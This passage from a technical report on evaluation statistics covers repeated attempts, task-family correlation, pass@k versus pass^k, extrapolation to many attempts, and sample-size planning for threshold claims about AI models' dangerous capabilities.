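The LeetCode figures come from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), in which Zhou, Wen and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the LeetCode website. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 problems alone. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.3 and answered each problem in one go, so ρ may well be lower for agents that work through many steps.

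The GPT-6 Astra result suggests that agents can be just as consistent. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (*CUA-SPEEDRUN*, 2026) ran the model five times, at low reasoning effort, on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. The last 200 of the 250 runs therefore added the equivalent of about three independent results. With a faster connection to the desktop, the results were a little more mixed, and the counts imply a ρ of about 0.83. The average score varied little across the five standard runs (standard deviation 1.8 percentage points), but this doesn't indicate how the model would do on 50 other tasks.

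GPT-6 Astra succeeded 87% of the time, far more often than models usually do at the hardest level. Results from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, are closer to the usual case. Its hardest level is level 3. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models, both now old, 64 times on each question. GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time, with a ρ of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time, with a ρ of 0.63. So ρ depends on the model as well as the tasks, and extra attempts may help most when a model is only beginning to succeed. Part of the randomness came from the test itself, though, because runs longer than 120 seconds counted as failures and another language model judged the answers.

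Mustahsan and colleagues describe a ρ below 0.5 as "poor reliability" because the agent's behaviour is hard to predict from one run. A low ρ also means that each repeated attempt adds more information, which helps an evaluator planning a test. Their confidence interval formula divides by the total number of runs, which gives 44% plus or minus 2 points for GPT-5 on level 3. With the design effect included, the margin for a claim about similar questions is 15 points.

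### Task families

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent draws, which fails for tasks from one family, because they share a codebase, an environment or a basic idea. If a test has F families, m tasks in each and n attempts at each task, the variance has three terms:

Var(average) = σ_f²/F + σ_t²/(F·m) + σ_w²/(F·m·n)

Here σ_f² is the variance between families and σ_t² is the variance between tasks in the same family. Extra attempts cannot make up for a shortage of tasks, and the same limit applies to adding tasks from the same family when there are too few families.

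In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether evaluators can predict the size of this effect before running a test. A source is whatever a group of problems has in common, so ρ here measures the correlation between problems from one source instead of between attempts at one problem. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, creates school maths problems by changing the details in a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's pass@1 score (its average success rate on single attempts) had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The standard deviation was 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates.

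Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on 15 of the questions behind the templates and predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates as with 100. On the other 85 questions, the measured ratio was 3.52. The simple design effect predicted only 2.77 because it doesn't account for the large share of available templates used in the 100-template test.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was 0.037, so tasks from the same repository have little more in common than tasks from different ones. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical spread for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

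Evaluators can also use the estimated ρ to correct an interval after the test. With ten templates of ten problems each, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 54% of the time. Multiplying its width by the square root of the design effect raised this to 93%. Across all the tests with fewer sources on both benchmarks, corrected intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for pass@1, though the correction fell short for pass@16. Resampling whole sources from the test results, a common alternative, did worse when there were few sources. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, the intervals from resampling never contained the true score.

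Suppose the hardest level has ten tasks in two families of five. If ρ within a family is 0.037, the ten tasks provide as much information as 8.7 independent ones, but if ρ is 0.74, they provide only as much as 2.5. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of ρ, and Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, which is more than most hard levels have. Earlier models' results on the same tasks are a possible substitute, but Qiu cautions that a ρ measured for one model may not hold for another. If every earlier model failed every task, their results contain no information about ρ. The safest course is to count each family as a single result, which assumes that ρ is 1.

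When tasks come in families, the evaluator also has to choose how to weight them in the average. Nguyen and Fithian compare three options. Equal weight for every task estimates performance on a randomly drawn task, and equal weight for every family estimates performance on a task from a randomly drawn family. METR (2026) compromises by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. If a model solves all three tasks in one family and fails the only task in each of two others, its score is 60% with equal task weights, 33% with equal family weights and 46% with METR's. With so few tasks, the weighting can determine whether the score is above a threshold, so the evaluator should choose the weights before the test.

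The interval has to account for task families, whatever weights are used. METR's method resamples families before tasks and attempts, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also resamples whole families in its analysis of METR's data.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

An evaluator often wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one. If both models attempt the same tasks, much of the task-to-task noise cancels, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. For models A and B, the variance of the difference between their averages is:

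Var(difference) = [σ_b²(A) + σ_b²(B) − 2·Cov(p_A, p_B)]/T + [σ_w²(A) + σ_w²(B)]/(T·n)

The covariance term measures how far the two models find the same tasks easy. If they attempt separate sets of tasks, it is zero.

Suppose both models have the variances from the GPT-5 example, each attempts five tasks, and their success probabilities have an assumed correlation of 0.8. If the models attempt separate sets of tasks, going from one attempt per task to six reduces the standard error of the difference from 32 percentage points to 27. If they attempt the same tasks, the standard error falls from 22 points to 14. Extra attempts help more in the second case because pairing removes most of the noise from differences between tasks, which extra attempts can't reduce.

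Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, once the comparisons were paired, the noise from repeated attempts was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half the problems need to differ by about 11 percentage points for significance in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many attempts to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to five tasks, but these exact gains won't carry over because Wang's method relies on a normal approximation that needs roughly a hundred questions or more.

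Some published standard errors for paired comparisons are smaller than pairing alone can explain. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 simulated banking-support tasks. The success rate rose from 48% to 62%, and they report a standard error of 1.2 percentage points for the gain, against 4.5 for an unpaired comparison. But with 20 attempts per task, random variation between attempts alone would produce a standard error of about 1.2 points. The reported error therefore seems to leave out the variation in gain between tasks, which was large, with 69 tasks improving and 28 getting worse. It is a sound standard error for those 104 tasks, but too small for banking-support tasks in general.

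A paired comparison can show that a new model is better than an old one without showing that it has crossed a threshold. To show that it has, the evaluator needs to estimate the new model's own success probability, and the uncertainty in that estimate depends on the full between-task variance.

### When more attempts are the better purchase

More attempts are the obvious choice when the claim covers only the tasks in the test, because the between-task term drops out and the variance is σ_w²/(T·n). In the GPT-5 example, six attempts at each of the five tasks would give a standard error of about 5 points for a claim about those tasks, compared with 19 for a claim about the whole class of tasks.

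Even one task can need many attempts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and scored every finished program on flights the agents had not seen. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that an evaluator would need between 39 and 113 runs of each agent to separate them reliably.

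With a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator doesn't have to divide the attempts equally. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) builds on Neyman allocation, a classical method that gives more attempts to tasks with noisier results. Ideally, each task's share is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the model's chance of solving task i, so tasks that the model always or never solves need few attempts. The evaluator has to use part of the budget to identify those tasks, and a few early failures can make a solvable task look impossible. When tasks get unequal numbers of attempts, the evaluator also needs to average within each task first and then across tasks, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) does, so that tasks with more attempts don't dominate the score.

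Extra attempts also help when success is rare but possible on every task. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any task in the class. With one attempt at each of five tasks, the evaluator has a 23% chance of seeing at least one success, and with six attempts at each the chance is 79%. One attempt at each of thirty different tasks would also give 79%. Now suppose the model always solves 5% of the tasks in the class and never solves the rest. The class average is the same, but with five tasks the chance of seeing a success stays at 23% however many attempts the model makes.

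Thirty failures look the same whether success is rare on every task or certain on a few, so the evaluator needs another reason to believe that it is rare on every task. An upper limit on the model's success probability on any one task would help. If no task in the class had a success probability above 20%, and the average was 5%, ρ could not exceed 0.16, and thirty runs on five tasks would be worth at least 16 independent results. Wang points out that a success on a very hard problem can be highly informative because it is unexpected, but the likely outcome is a failure, and the evaluator learns very little from a result that everyone expected.

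Finally, an evaluator may have no new tasks to buy, or may find them too expensive. If each new task costs c_task to prepare and each attempt costs c_attempt, Zhou and colleagues give the number of attempts per task that yields the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

n* = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_task/c_attempt)]

On their programming benchmark, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. Long tasks are expensive to prepare, but attempts at them can be expensive too. At $100 an hour, the 512 hours of human attempts needed to time a 128-hour task cost $51,200. Suppose that building the task costs the same amount, for a total of $102,400, and that ρ is 0.67, as in the GPT-5 example. If each attempt used the full $25,600 budget from METR's protocol, the best number of attempts per task would be between one and two. At $1,000 an attempt,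 it would be about seven. If the evaluator could use the task to test ten models, only a tenth of the task's cost would count towards each test. The best number at $1,000 an attempt would then fall to about two.

A rough estimate of these costs is good enough, because the variance changes slowly near the best number of attempts per problem. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, making five attempts per problem instead of the optimal 16 widened the interval by only 1.3%. They recommend starting with two or three attempts per problem, even where more problems would be a better use of the budget. With only one attempt per problem, the evaluator cannot separate σ_b² from σ_w², so cannot tell whether more attempts would help.

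## Choosing between pass@1, pass@k and other success rules

When a model attempts each task several times, the evaluator has to decide what counts as solving it. The rule may require only one success in ten attempts, or it may require success on every attempt. This choice often matters more than the choice of interval, because the same results can put a model well above a threshold under one rule and well below it under another.

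Apart from the average success rate, evaluators mostly use two rules. If a model's success probability on a task is p, and its attempts are independent:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k

Both formulas give p when k is 1, so pass@1 is the success probability. For a whole level, the evaluator calculates the value for each task and then averages over the tasks. Putting the level's average success rate into either formula generally gives a different answer.

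### Estimating pass@k from a few attempts

In practice the evaluator knows only that c of n attempts succeeded. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator in 2021, in their paper on OpenAI's coding model Codex. It considers every way of choosing k of the n attempts, and takes the share of choices that include at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Both estimators are unbiased, so their averages over many repetitions of the test approach the true values.

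Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. Pass@1 is 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The only set of ten attempts includes the three successes, so pass@10 is 1. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 3 contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.07. No set of five contains only successes, so pass^5 is 0.

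Substituting the observed rate of 0.3 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.83 for pass@5. Milletarì and Kundu show that this kind of substitution overestimates pass^k on average. By the same reasoning, it underestimates pass@k, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Their variance formula gives a standard error of about 21 percentage points for the pass@5 estimate of 0.92, compared with 14 for pass@1. If all ten attempts fail, the estimated standard error is zero for every k, the same fault as in the textbook interval.

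The estimator only works when n is at least k, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k. When n equals k, there is only one way to choose the attempts, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. With ten attempts, a model that solves a task once gets the same estimated pass@10 as one that solves it every time. If the true success probability is 5%, the true pass@10 is about 0.40, but the estimate from ten attempts can only be 0 or 1.

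### How the rule changes the verdict

| Success probability | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5%, well below a 20% threshold, but its pass@10 is about 40%, twice the threshold. Switching from pass@1 to pass@10 while keeping the 20% threshold effectively lowers the required success rate per attempt on that task to 2.2%.

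Across several tasks, the choice of rule can also change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and model B always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest. B scores 15% on both pass@1 and pass@10, while A scores 5% on pass@1 but 40% on pass@10. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k from 1 to 256, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Milletarì and Kundu found a milder case, in which further training clearly raised a model's overall pass@1 on their simulated business tasks, but the gain was no longer significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

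Different success rules can give very different scores on the same hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 planning and scheduling problems from operations research and classed 34 of them as hard. One agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran three times on every task. On the hard tasks, it succeeded in 14 of 102 attempts (13.7%). It solved 11 of the 34 tasks at least once, but only one all three times. It must therefore have solved nine tasks once, one twice and one three times, and never solved the other 23.

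| Rule | Hard tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts (pass@1) | n/a | 14% |
| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 11 of 34 | 32% |
| A majority of the three | 2 of 34 | 6% |
| All three (pass^3) | 1 of 34 | 3% |

*EpiBench* (2026), a test of agents on biological data analysis, reports the average and, as a supplement, whether an agent passed any, most or all of its three attempts at each task.

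Thirty-four tasks are too few to show whether the agent has crossed a 20% threshold. Its score is above 20% on pass@3 and below 20% on the other three rules. But if the evaluator treats each task as one result, the 95% interval is about 19% to 49% for pass@3 and 6% to 22% for the average success rate, so both include the threshold. The selection of runs may also make the agent look more consistent than it is, because two runs came from the same job and Li and colleagues chose the third as the complete run closest to their main results.

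An agent with a 13.7% chance of solving each hard task would be expected to solve about 12 of the 34 at least once in three runs, close to the 11 observed. The successes were therefore spread thinly over many tasks. On computer-use tasks, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either almost always or almost never. When successes are spread thinly, pass@k keeps rising with k, and an attacker gains a lot from retrying.

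### What a run of failures rules out

After n failures and no successes on one task, the exact one-sided 95% bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Putting this into the formula for pass@k gives:

upper bound on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

When k equals n, the bound is 95%, whatever n is. Ten failures therefore rule out only a pass@10 above 95%, and the same is true of a hundred failures and pass@100. The standard estimate of pass@k is zero in both cases, even though the evidence is very weak.

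To show that pass@k is below some level t, the evaluator needs at least k × ln(0.05)/ln(1 − t) failures in a row:

| Claim about one task | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 failures | 44 | 433 |
| Below 20% | 14 | 135 | 1,343 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 285 | 2,844 |

The cost of showing that pass@k on a task is below 50% rises almost exactly in proportion to k. METR's protocol would allow $25,600 per attempt on a 128-hour task, so showing this for pass@10 on one such task would cost about $1.1 million.

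A claim about the class of tasks is easier to support in one respect, because each new task adds another yes-or-no result. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of five randomly drawn tasks, the class average of pass@10 is below 45% with 95% confidence. But the evaluator still can't say much about pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts per task. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives a bound that holds however success probabilities vary across the class. Under the one-sided version of that bound, pass@100 could still be as high as 99.7% after the same fifty failures.

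### Matching k to the threat

Pass@k measures the success rate of an attacker who can make k attempts, tell which one worked, and keep going after the others fail. If any of these conditions does not hold, pass@k at that k overstates the danger.

Someone trying to break into a server can easily tell whether they have succeeded. But someone with ten designs for a device and no way to test them has to pick one, and if they pick at random, their chance of success is pass@1.

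Failed tries can also end an attack. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the defender has a chance d of detecting and stopping the attacker after each failure. The chance that the attacker succeeds within k tries is then p × (1 − r^k)/(1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d). With p at 5% and ten tries, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time if there is no risk of detection, 19% if each failure carries a 20% risk, and 10% if it carries a 50% risk. In the last case, pass@2 is also about 10%, so it describes the threat well even if the attacker could make many more tries.

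Other attackers do better than pass@k suggests because they learn from failed attempts, while the formula treats attempts as independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes agents that repair their code after an error and attackers who adjust their prompts after a refusal. An evaluator who expects attackers to learn from failure should include that learning within each attempt, for example by letting the agent see what went wrong and try again, and score the whole sequence as one attempt.

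*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises pass@k in tests of agents that operate a computer. On a benchmark that never changes, pass@k equals the success rate of a policy that stores one successful sequence of actions and replays it blindly, so it is a poor measure of how reliable the agent would be in use. This is a good objection if the aim is to test whether an assistant is dependable. But pass@k is the right measure for an attacker with a copy of the target system, who could rehearse until something worked and then replay it on the real one.

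Pass^k fits the rarer threats in which one failure ruins the plan. If a model has to get past the same kind of defence ten times without failing once, an 80% success rate per attempt gives it only an 11% chance of doing so.

The token budget raises a similar choice. An attacker with enough money for a billion tokens could make ten attempts of 100 million tokens each or a single long one. If p is 5% at 100 million tokens, the long attempt is better only if its success probability is above 40%. Singh and Singh point out that changing a resource cap, a prompt or a scoring rule changes the quantity that the test measures, so a pass@10 result is incomplete without the cap per attempt. The evaluator should also report n and c for each task so that readers can calculate pass@k for any k up to n.

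ORAgentBench suggests that a bigger budget doesn't always help. Each agent had 45 minutes per task, and across fourteen combinations of model and software, the pass rate didn't rise steadily with running time or cost. More than half of the failures happened because the agent missed or misread the rules of the problem, which extra computing time may not fix. But these results compare different models, so they can't show how much any one model would gain from a longer limit.

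### The case for estimating the success probability instead

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* for dropping pass@k because it gives unstable rankings of models, particularly when k is close to the number of attempts. They would replace it with a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success probability, with an interval. With a uniform prior on each question, c successes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2) for that question, and the evaluator averages these estimates over the questions. This ranks models in the same order as the average success rate.

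A comparison of the Bayesian estimate with pass@k used 11 models and four sets of competition maths problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. It measured how many attempts it took for each method's ranking of the models to settle on the ranking from all 80. On one set, the Bayesian estimate took about 44 attempts on average and pass@k about 70. On another, they took 27 and 49. On the remaining two sets, the pass@k ranking often didn't settle.

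However, the reference ranking was based on average success, so the experiment shows only that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the higher average. Evaluators who want that ranking should take the advice, but the experiment doesn't show that pass@k is a bad measure of what an attacker could achieve with k tries. Models A and B above rank differently on pass@1 and pass@10, and a test like this one would count the pass@10 ranking as an error. Hariri and colleagues also objected that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one.

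The uniform prior also inflates estimates at the hardest level. Suppose a model fails all three attempts at each of 34 tasks. The estimate for every task is 1/5, so the average is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 25%. The interval is this narrow because each task has its own independent prior, so averaging counts 34 optimistic guesses as separate evidence. Rankings are unaffected because every model gets the same boost, but a verdict about a threshold could be badly wrong. An evaluator who wants a Bayesian estimate here should use a prior that the tasks share, so that failures on some tasks lower the estimate for the others.

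For a single task, the Bayesian approach works well with pass@k. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the standard estimate of pass@10 is zero. With a uniform prior, the chance that at least one of the next ten attempts succeeds is 10/21, or 48%. With the more sceptical Beta(1, 9) prior, it is 34%. Both estimates are more useful to a developer than zero, and the chance of at least one success is what matters when one success is enough to cause harm. For example, if each attempt to break into a bank has a 5% chance of success, attackers who can try ten times in secret have a 40% chance of getting in, so reporting only the 5% would understate the risk.

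It is probably best to estimate each task's success probability p, with its uncertainty, and then convert it to pass@k at the k that fits the threat. For a single task, the evaluator can convert the interval by converting each end, because pass@k always rises with p. For 3 successes in 10, the Bayesian interval of 11% to 61% becomes a pass@10 of 69% to almost 100%.

### Why intervals for pass@16 fell short

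Intervals for the average pass@k of a whole class are harder to get right. Qiu's correction for problems from the same template worked well for pass@1 but not for pass@16. With 16 attempts at each problem, the corrected 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true score 85% of the time with 20 templates of five problems each, and 76% of the time with ten templates of ten problems each.

Qiu suggests two possible causes of the low coverage but could not separate them. The pilot, with 15 source questions, may have been too small to estimate how much pass@16 varies between templates. The estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for pass@1. A pilot with 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%, which supports this explanation, but coverage was still too low. The simple correction may also leave out features of the sampling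 plan that matter more for pass@16 than for pass@1.

Since k equalled n, each problem also produced only one yes-or-no result. One result per problem isn't enough to tell whether a failure was bad luck or whether the problem was harder for the model than others from the same template. Qiu advises evaluators to label intervals for any k above 1 as uncalibrated.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

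A model with millions of users may receive the same dangerous request thousands of times, but running thousands of attempts at a long task is impractical for evaluators. They may therefore want to measure pass@k for small k and extrapolate to larger k.

Pass@k at large k is hard to estimate from a few attempts because it depends on tasks the model almost never solves. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance per attempt of solving each task, and another has no chance at all. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the second model will fail all 100, and the first has a 90% chance of doing the same. But the first model's pass@1000 is 63%, while the second's is zero.

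The curve's shape at large k depends on how many tasks have success probabilities close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) both derive the relationship. If the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b). If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). If b is 0.5, many more tasks are nearly impossible, and halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. If almost no tasks are nearly impossible, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k.

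The simplest way to extrapolate pass@k to larger k is to fit a straight line on logarithmic scales. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicts pass rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and a power law usually holds only at values of k beyond the data. They instead fit a beta distribution of success probabilities across tasks to the counts of successes, and calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also give more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes. They show that, for a given k, the ideal share of attempts for a task with success probability p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest when p is 1/(2k). For pass@10, the tasks that should get the most attempts are therefore those the model solves about 5% of the time.

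The method was tested on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in coding, maths and harmful requests. Using at most 1,000 attempts in total, it predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than the earlier methods.

Singh and Singh show how much of such a forecast comes from the assumed distribution. With n attempts per task, the counts of successes determine pass@k for k up to n. Beyond that, different distributions of success probabilities can produce exactly the same counts and different values of pass@k, so even an unlimited number of tasks would generally not settle the question. They calculated the full range of pass@1000 values that would fit perfect knowledge of the counts at 16 attempts per task:

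| Problems and model | Range of pass@1000 consistent with 16 attempts per task | Value from 10,000 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 83–99.9% | 93% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 92–99.997% | 97% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 22–50% | 29% |

CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, is the closest of these to a hardest level, since the model never solved 87 of its 140 problems in 10,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per task, the range for CodeContests shrank almost to a point, and the MATH ranges shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point either way. More tasks give a better estimate of the average at small k, but only more attempts at each task reduce this kind of ambiguity. An evaluator making claims about large k therefore has good reason to depart from the usual advice to spread the budget over as many tasks as possible.

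The beta distribution did fairly well on the MATH problems, where it predicted a pass@1000 of 91% for the smaller model, against a best estimate of 93%. On a set of easier maths problems, it understated the share left unsolved by a factor of at least 85, because it failed to account for a single very hard problem among many easy ones. It is also no use when every attempt at the hardest level has failed, because the best-fitting beta distribution then puts all its weight on a success rate of zero and predicts that the model will never succeed.

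To avoid repeated sampling, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity how often it would solve a problem. On 500 maths problems, the probe's predictions of pass@64 for Qwen3-8B had a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 39 points when each problem was judged by whether one attempt succeeded. But a probe has to learn from problems with known success rates, and the hardest level of a capability ladder has very few such problems.

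## Working out how many hard tasks are needed

Before building any tasks, an evaluator can calculate what a test will be able to establish. A sample size chosen for convenience can be far too small, as some recent tests show. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, tests for a preference for legality as large as the one seen in people, who chose the lawful option 68% of the time rather than 50%. Detecting that preference with 80% power takes about fifty trials, and the first version of the test has six. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measures how well one agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another. Its results for a single pair of models in a single environment have less than 80% power to detect any effect smaller than 40 percentage points. Both papers report these limits, and *Inter-Agent Influence* bases its conclusions on pooled results. *Evaluation Cards*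 (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, would have every evaluator justify the sample size and state the smallest effect the test could detect.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the threshold, the smallest crossing worth detecting, and the two error rates.
2. Calculate how many independent results the claim needs.
3. Convert that number into tasks and attempts.
4. Price the design, and return to step 1 if it costs too much.

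The evaluator sets the threshold according to the decision the test will inform, then chooses a higher success probability at which missing a crossing would be serious. Both numbers are needed because no test of practical size can reliably detect a model just above the threshold. By convention, researchers set the false alarm rate at 5% and the power at 80%, but an evaluator who worries more about missed crossings than about delays from false alarms may want to raise both.

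The size of the gap matters most, because the number of results needed to detect a gap grows roughly with its inverse square. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point difference between two coding agents takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

### Ceiling claims with no successes

The exact upper bound after n failures in a row comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. To plan a test, the evaluator fixes the ceiling p and solves for n instead:

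n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

Medical researchers plan small safety trials in the same way. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. They would need nine such patients for 95% confidence.

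| Ceiling | Results needed if all fail | Results needed if one succeeds | Upper bound if one succeeds in the all-fail plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 66% |
| 30% | 9 | 14 | 43% |
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30% |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 15% |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1.6% |

To claim a ceiling of 20%, an evaluator needs 14 results if there are no successes and 22 if there is one. An evaluator who planned 14 results and saw one success can claim a ceiling of only 30%. Running eight more attempts and then applying the 22-result row would give a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% two chances to be judged below that rate. Such a model would fail all 14 attempts 4.4% of the time, and would succeed once in the first 14 and then fail the next eight another 2.6% of the time, so the error rate is 7%. The evaluator has to choose the row before the test or use a stopping rule that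 allows for the second look.

The all-fail plan also often fails to confirm that a model is below the ceiling when it really is. A model with a 5% success probability will succeed at least once in fourteen attempts 51% of the time, which leaves the evaluator unable to support a true claim. With thirty attempts and up to two successes allowed, the confidence is still 95%, and the same model passes 81% of the time. An evaluator who expects occasional successes should plan for the larger test from the start.

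A single success does not make the model look dangerous, either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) weighs test results by likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a result is under one hypothesis as under another. Fourteen failures are 11 times as likely from a model with a 5% success probability as from one with 20%. One success in fourteen no longer supports the 95% ceiling claim, but it is still 2.3 times as likely from the 5% model, so it favors the lower rate.

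The table also applies to claims of high reliability, with successes and failures swapped. Showing that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time takes 299 successes without a failure. METR cites the number of tasks needed as one reason it doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% reliability, and adds that a few broken tasks would badly distort such a figure.

### Crossing claims

For a crossing claim, suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and the evaluator wants to detect a model that succeeds 50% of the time. The cut-off is the smallest number of successes that a model at exactly 20% would reach no more than 5% of the time. The binomial distribution then gives the false alarm rate at 20% and the power at 50%.

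| Independent results | Successes needed | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 62% |
| 11 | 6 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 14 | 6 | 4.4% | 79% |
| 15 | 7 | 1.8% | 70% |
| 17 | 7 | 3.8% | 83% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 87% |

Five tasks, with one attempt at each, would miss a model with a 50% success rate about four times in five. Ten tasks would still miss it 38% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes at least 17 tasks.

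Adding an eleventh task lowers the test's power from 62% to 50%. The cut-off must be a whole number of successes, so it rises one success at a time, and each rise makes the test suddenly stricter. With eleven tasks, a cut-off of five would give a false alarm rate of 5.04%, just over the limit, so the cut-off has to rise to six. The power then climbs as the evaluator adds tasks, until the cut-off rises again.

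Clinical researchers know this pattern from early cancer trials, which test a response rate against a fixed benchmark with a few dozen patients. Howman (2013), in *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes*, advises them to look at neighbouring designs and relax an error rate slightly where that reduces the number of patients needed. An evaluator with eleven tasks who accepted a false-positive rate of 5.04% instead of 5% could keep the cut-off at five solved tasks and have 73% power. This is sensible, provided the evaluator sets the rate before the test.

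*Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials* (Hutson, 2025) removes the jumps by adding a tiny random number to the count of successes. One lung cancer trial needed 35 patients to tell a 20% response rate from a 40% one with 80% power, and Hutson's method would have needed 32. But the random number in effect decides borderline cases, so two evaluators with identical results could reach opposite verdicts. Saving three tasks in 35 hardly seems worth that risk in a safety test.

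Smaller gaps take more results to detect. In the trial, detecting a model at 40% requires at least 35 independent results, compared with 17 for a model at 50%.

### Comparing two models

A comparison needs more results than a test against a fixed threshold, because both success probabilities are uncertain. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the standard formula for the number needed in each group, at a two-sided 5% error rate and 80% power:

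n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For success probabilities of 30% and 60%, the two terms in the square brackets are 1.38 and 0.56, so n is 1.94²/0.09, or about 42 independent attempts for each model. The formula relies on a normal approximation, and the usual correction for whole-number counts raises n to 49. The corrected figure is safer for an evaluator who plans to use Fisher's exact test.

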